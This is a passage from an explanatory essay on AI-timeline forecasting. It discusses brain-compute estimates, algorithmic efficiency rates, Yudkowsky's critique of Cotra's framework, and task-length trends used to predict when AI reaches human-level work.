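Cotra's 2020 forecast dealt with this by estimating training compute from the brain's FLOP/s. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives her brain figure as about 1e15 FLOP/s and describes Carlsmith's methods as converging on a range from 1e15 to 1e21. That range omits the lower half of his uncertainty. For one type of brain model, Carlsmith assigns about 30% probability to a requirement between 1e13 and 1e15, another 30% to 1e15 to 1e17, and only about 20% to 1e17 to 1e21. A forecaster who treated 1e15 as the minimum would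 consider only revisions that make the forecast date later.

Other inputs can matter as much as the brain estimate. Cotra assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, which makes training about 14 times as efficient after ten years. Later data suggested 200% a year, which makes it about 59,000 times as efficient. The difference is 3.6 orders of magnitude, nearly as much as changing p from 1 to 0.0001.

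In 2021 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He expected human-level AI to use computing power so differently from a brain that estimates of the brain's computing power would be little help in predicting when such AI would arrive. He pointed out that nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. Karnofsky replied that he valued Cotra's framework more for putting rough bounds on the date than for pinpointing it.

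The functional method partly avoids Yudkowsky's objection, because c is the computation used by a real artificial network, which need not resemble anything in the brain. But dividing by v relies on the assumption that a machine will need more computation wherever the brain has more tissue, and the objection fully applies to that assumption. Karnofsky's reply is reasonable if the bounds are wide. However, an estimate of the computation sufficient to run a human-level system doesn't firmly limit how much is needed to train one, since the training method could be very inefficient.

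By 2026 forecasters could rely much more on what AI systems had already done. One common approach measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and tracks the task length at which AI systems succeed half the time. If that length is one hour and doubles every four months, it would reach 160 hours, about a month of work, after 7.3 doublings, or roughly two and a half years. This calculation does not depend on neurons, the visual cortex or p.

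Such a forecast still needs a task specification. The predicted date depends on how often systems have to succeed, because the tasks they can complete half the time are longer than those they can complete nine times in ten. It also depends on which tasks the testers include. Even if a trend measured on programming problems continues for years, it may not help predict when a robot will be able to pick up a cup.
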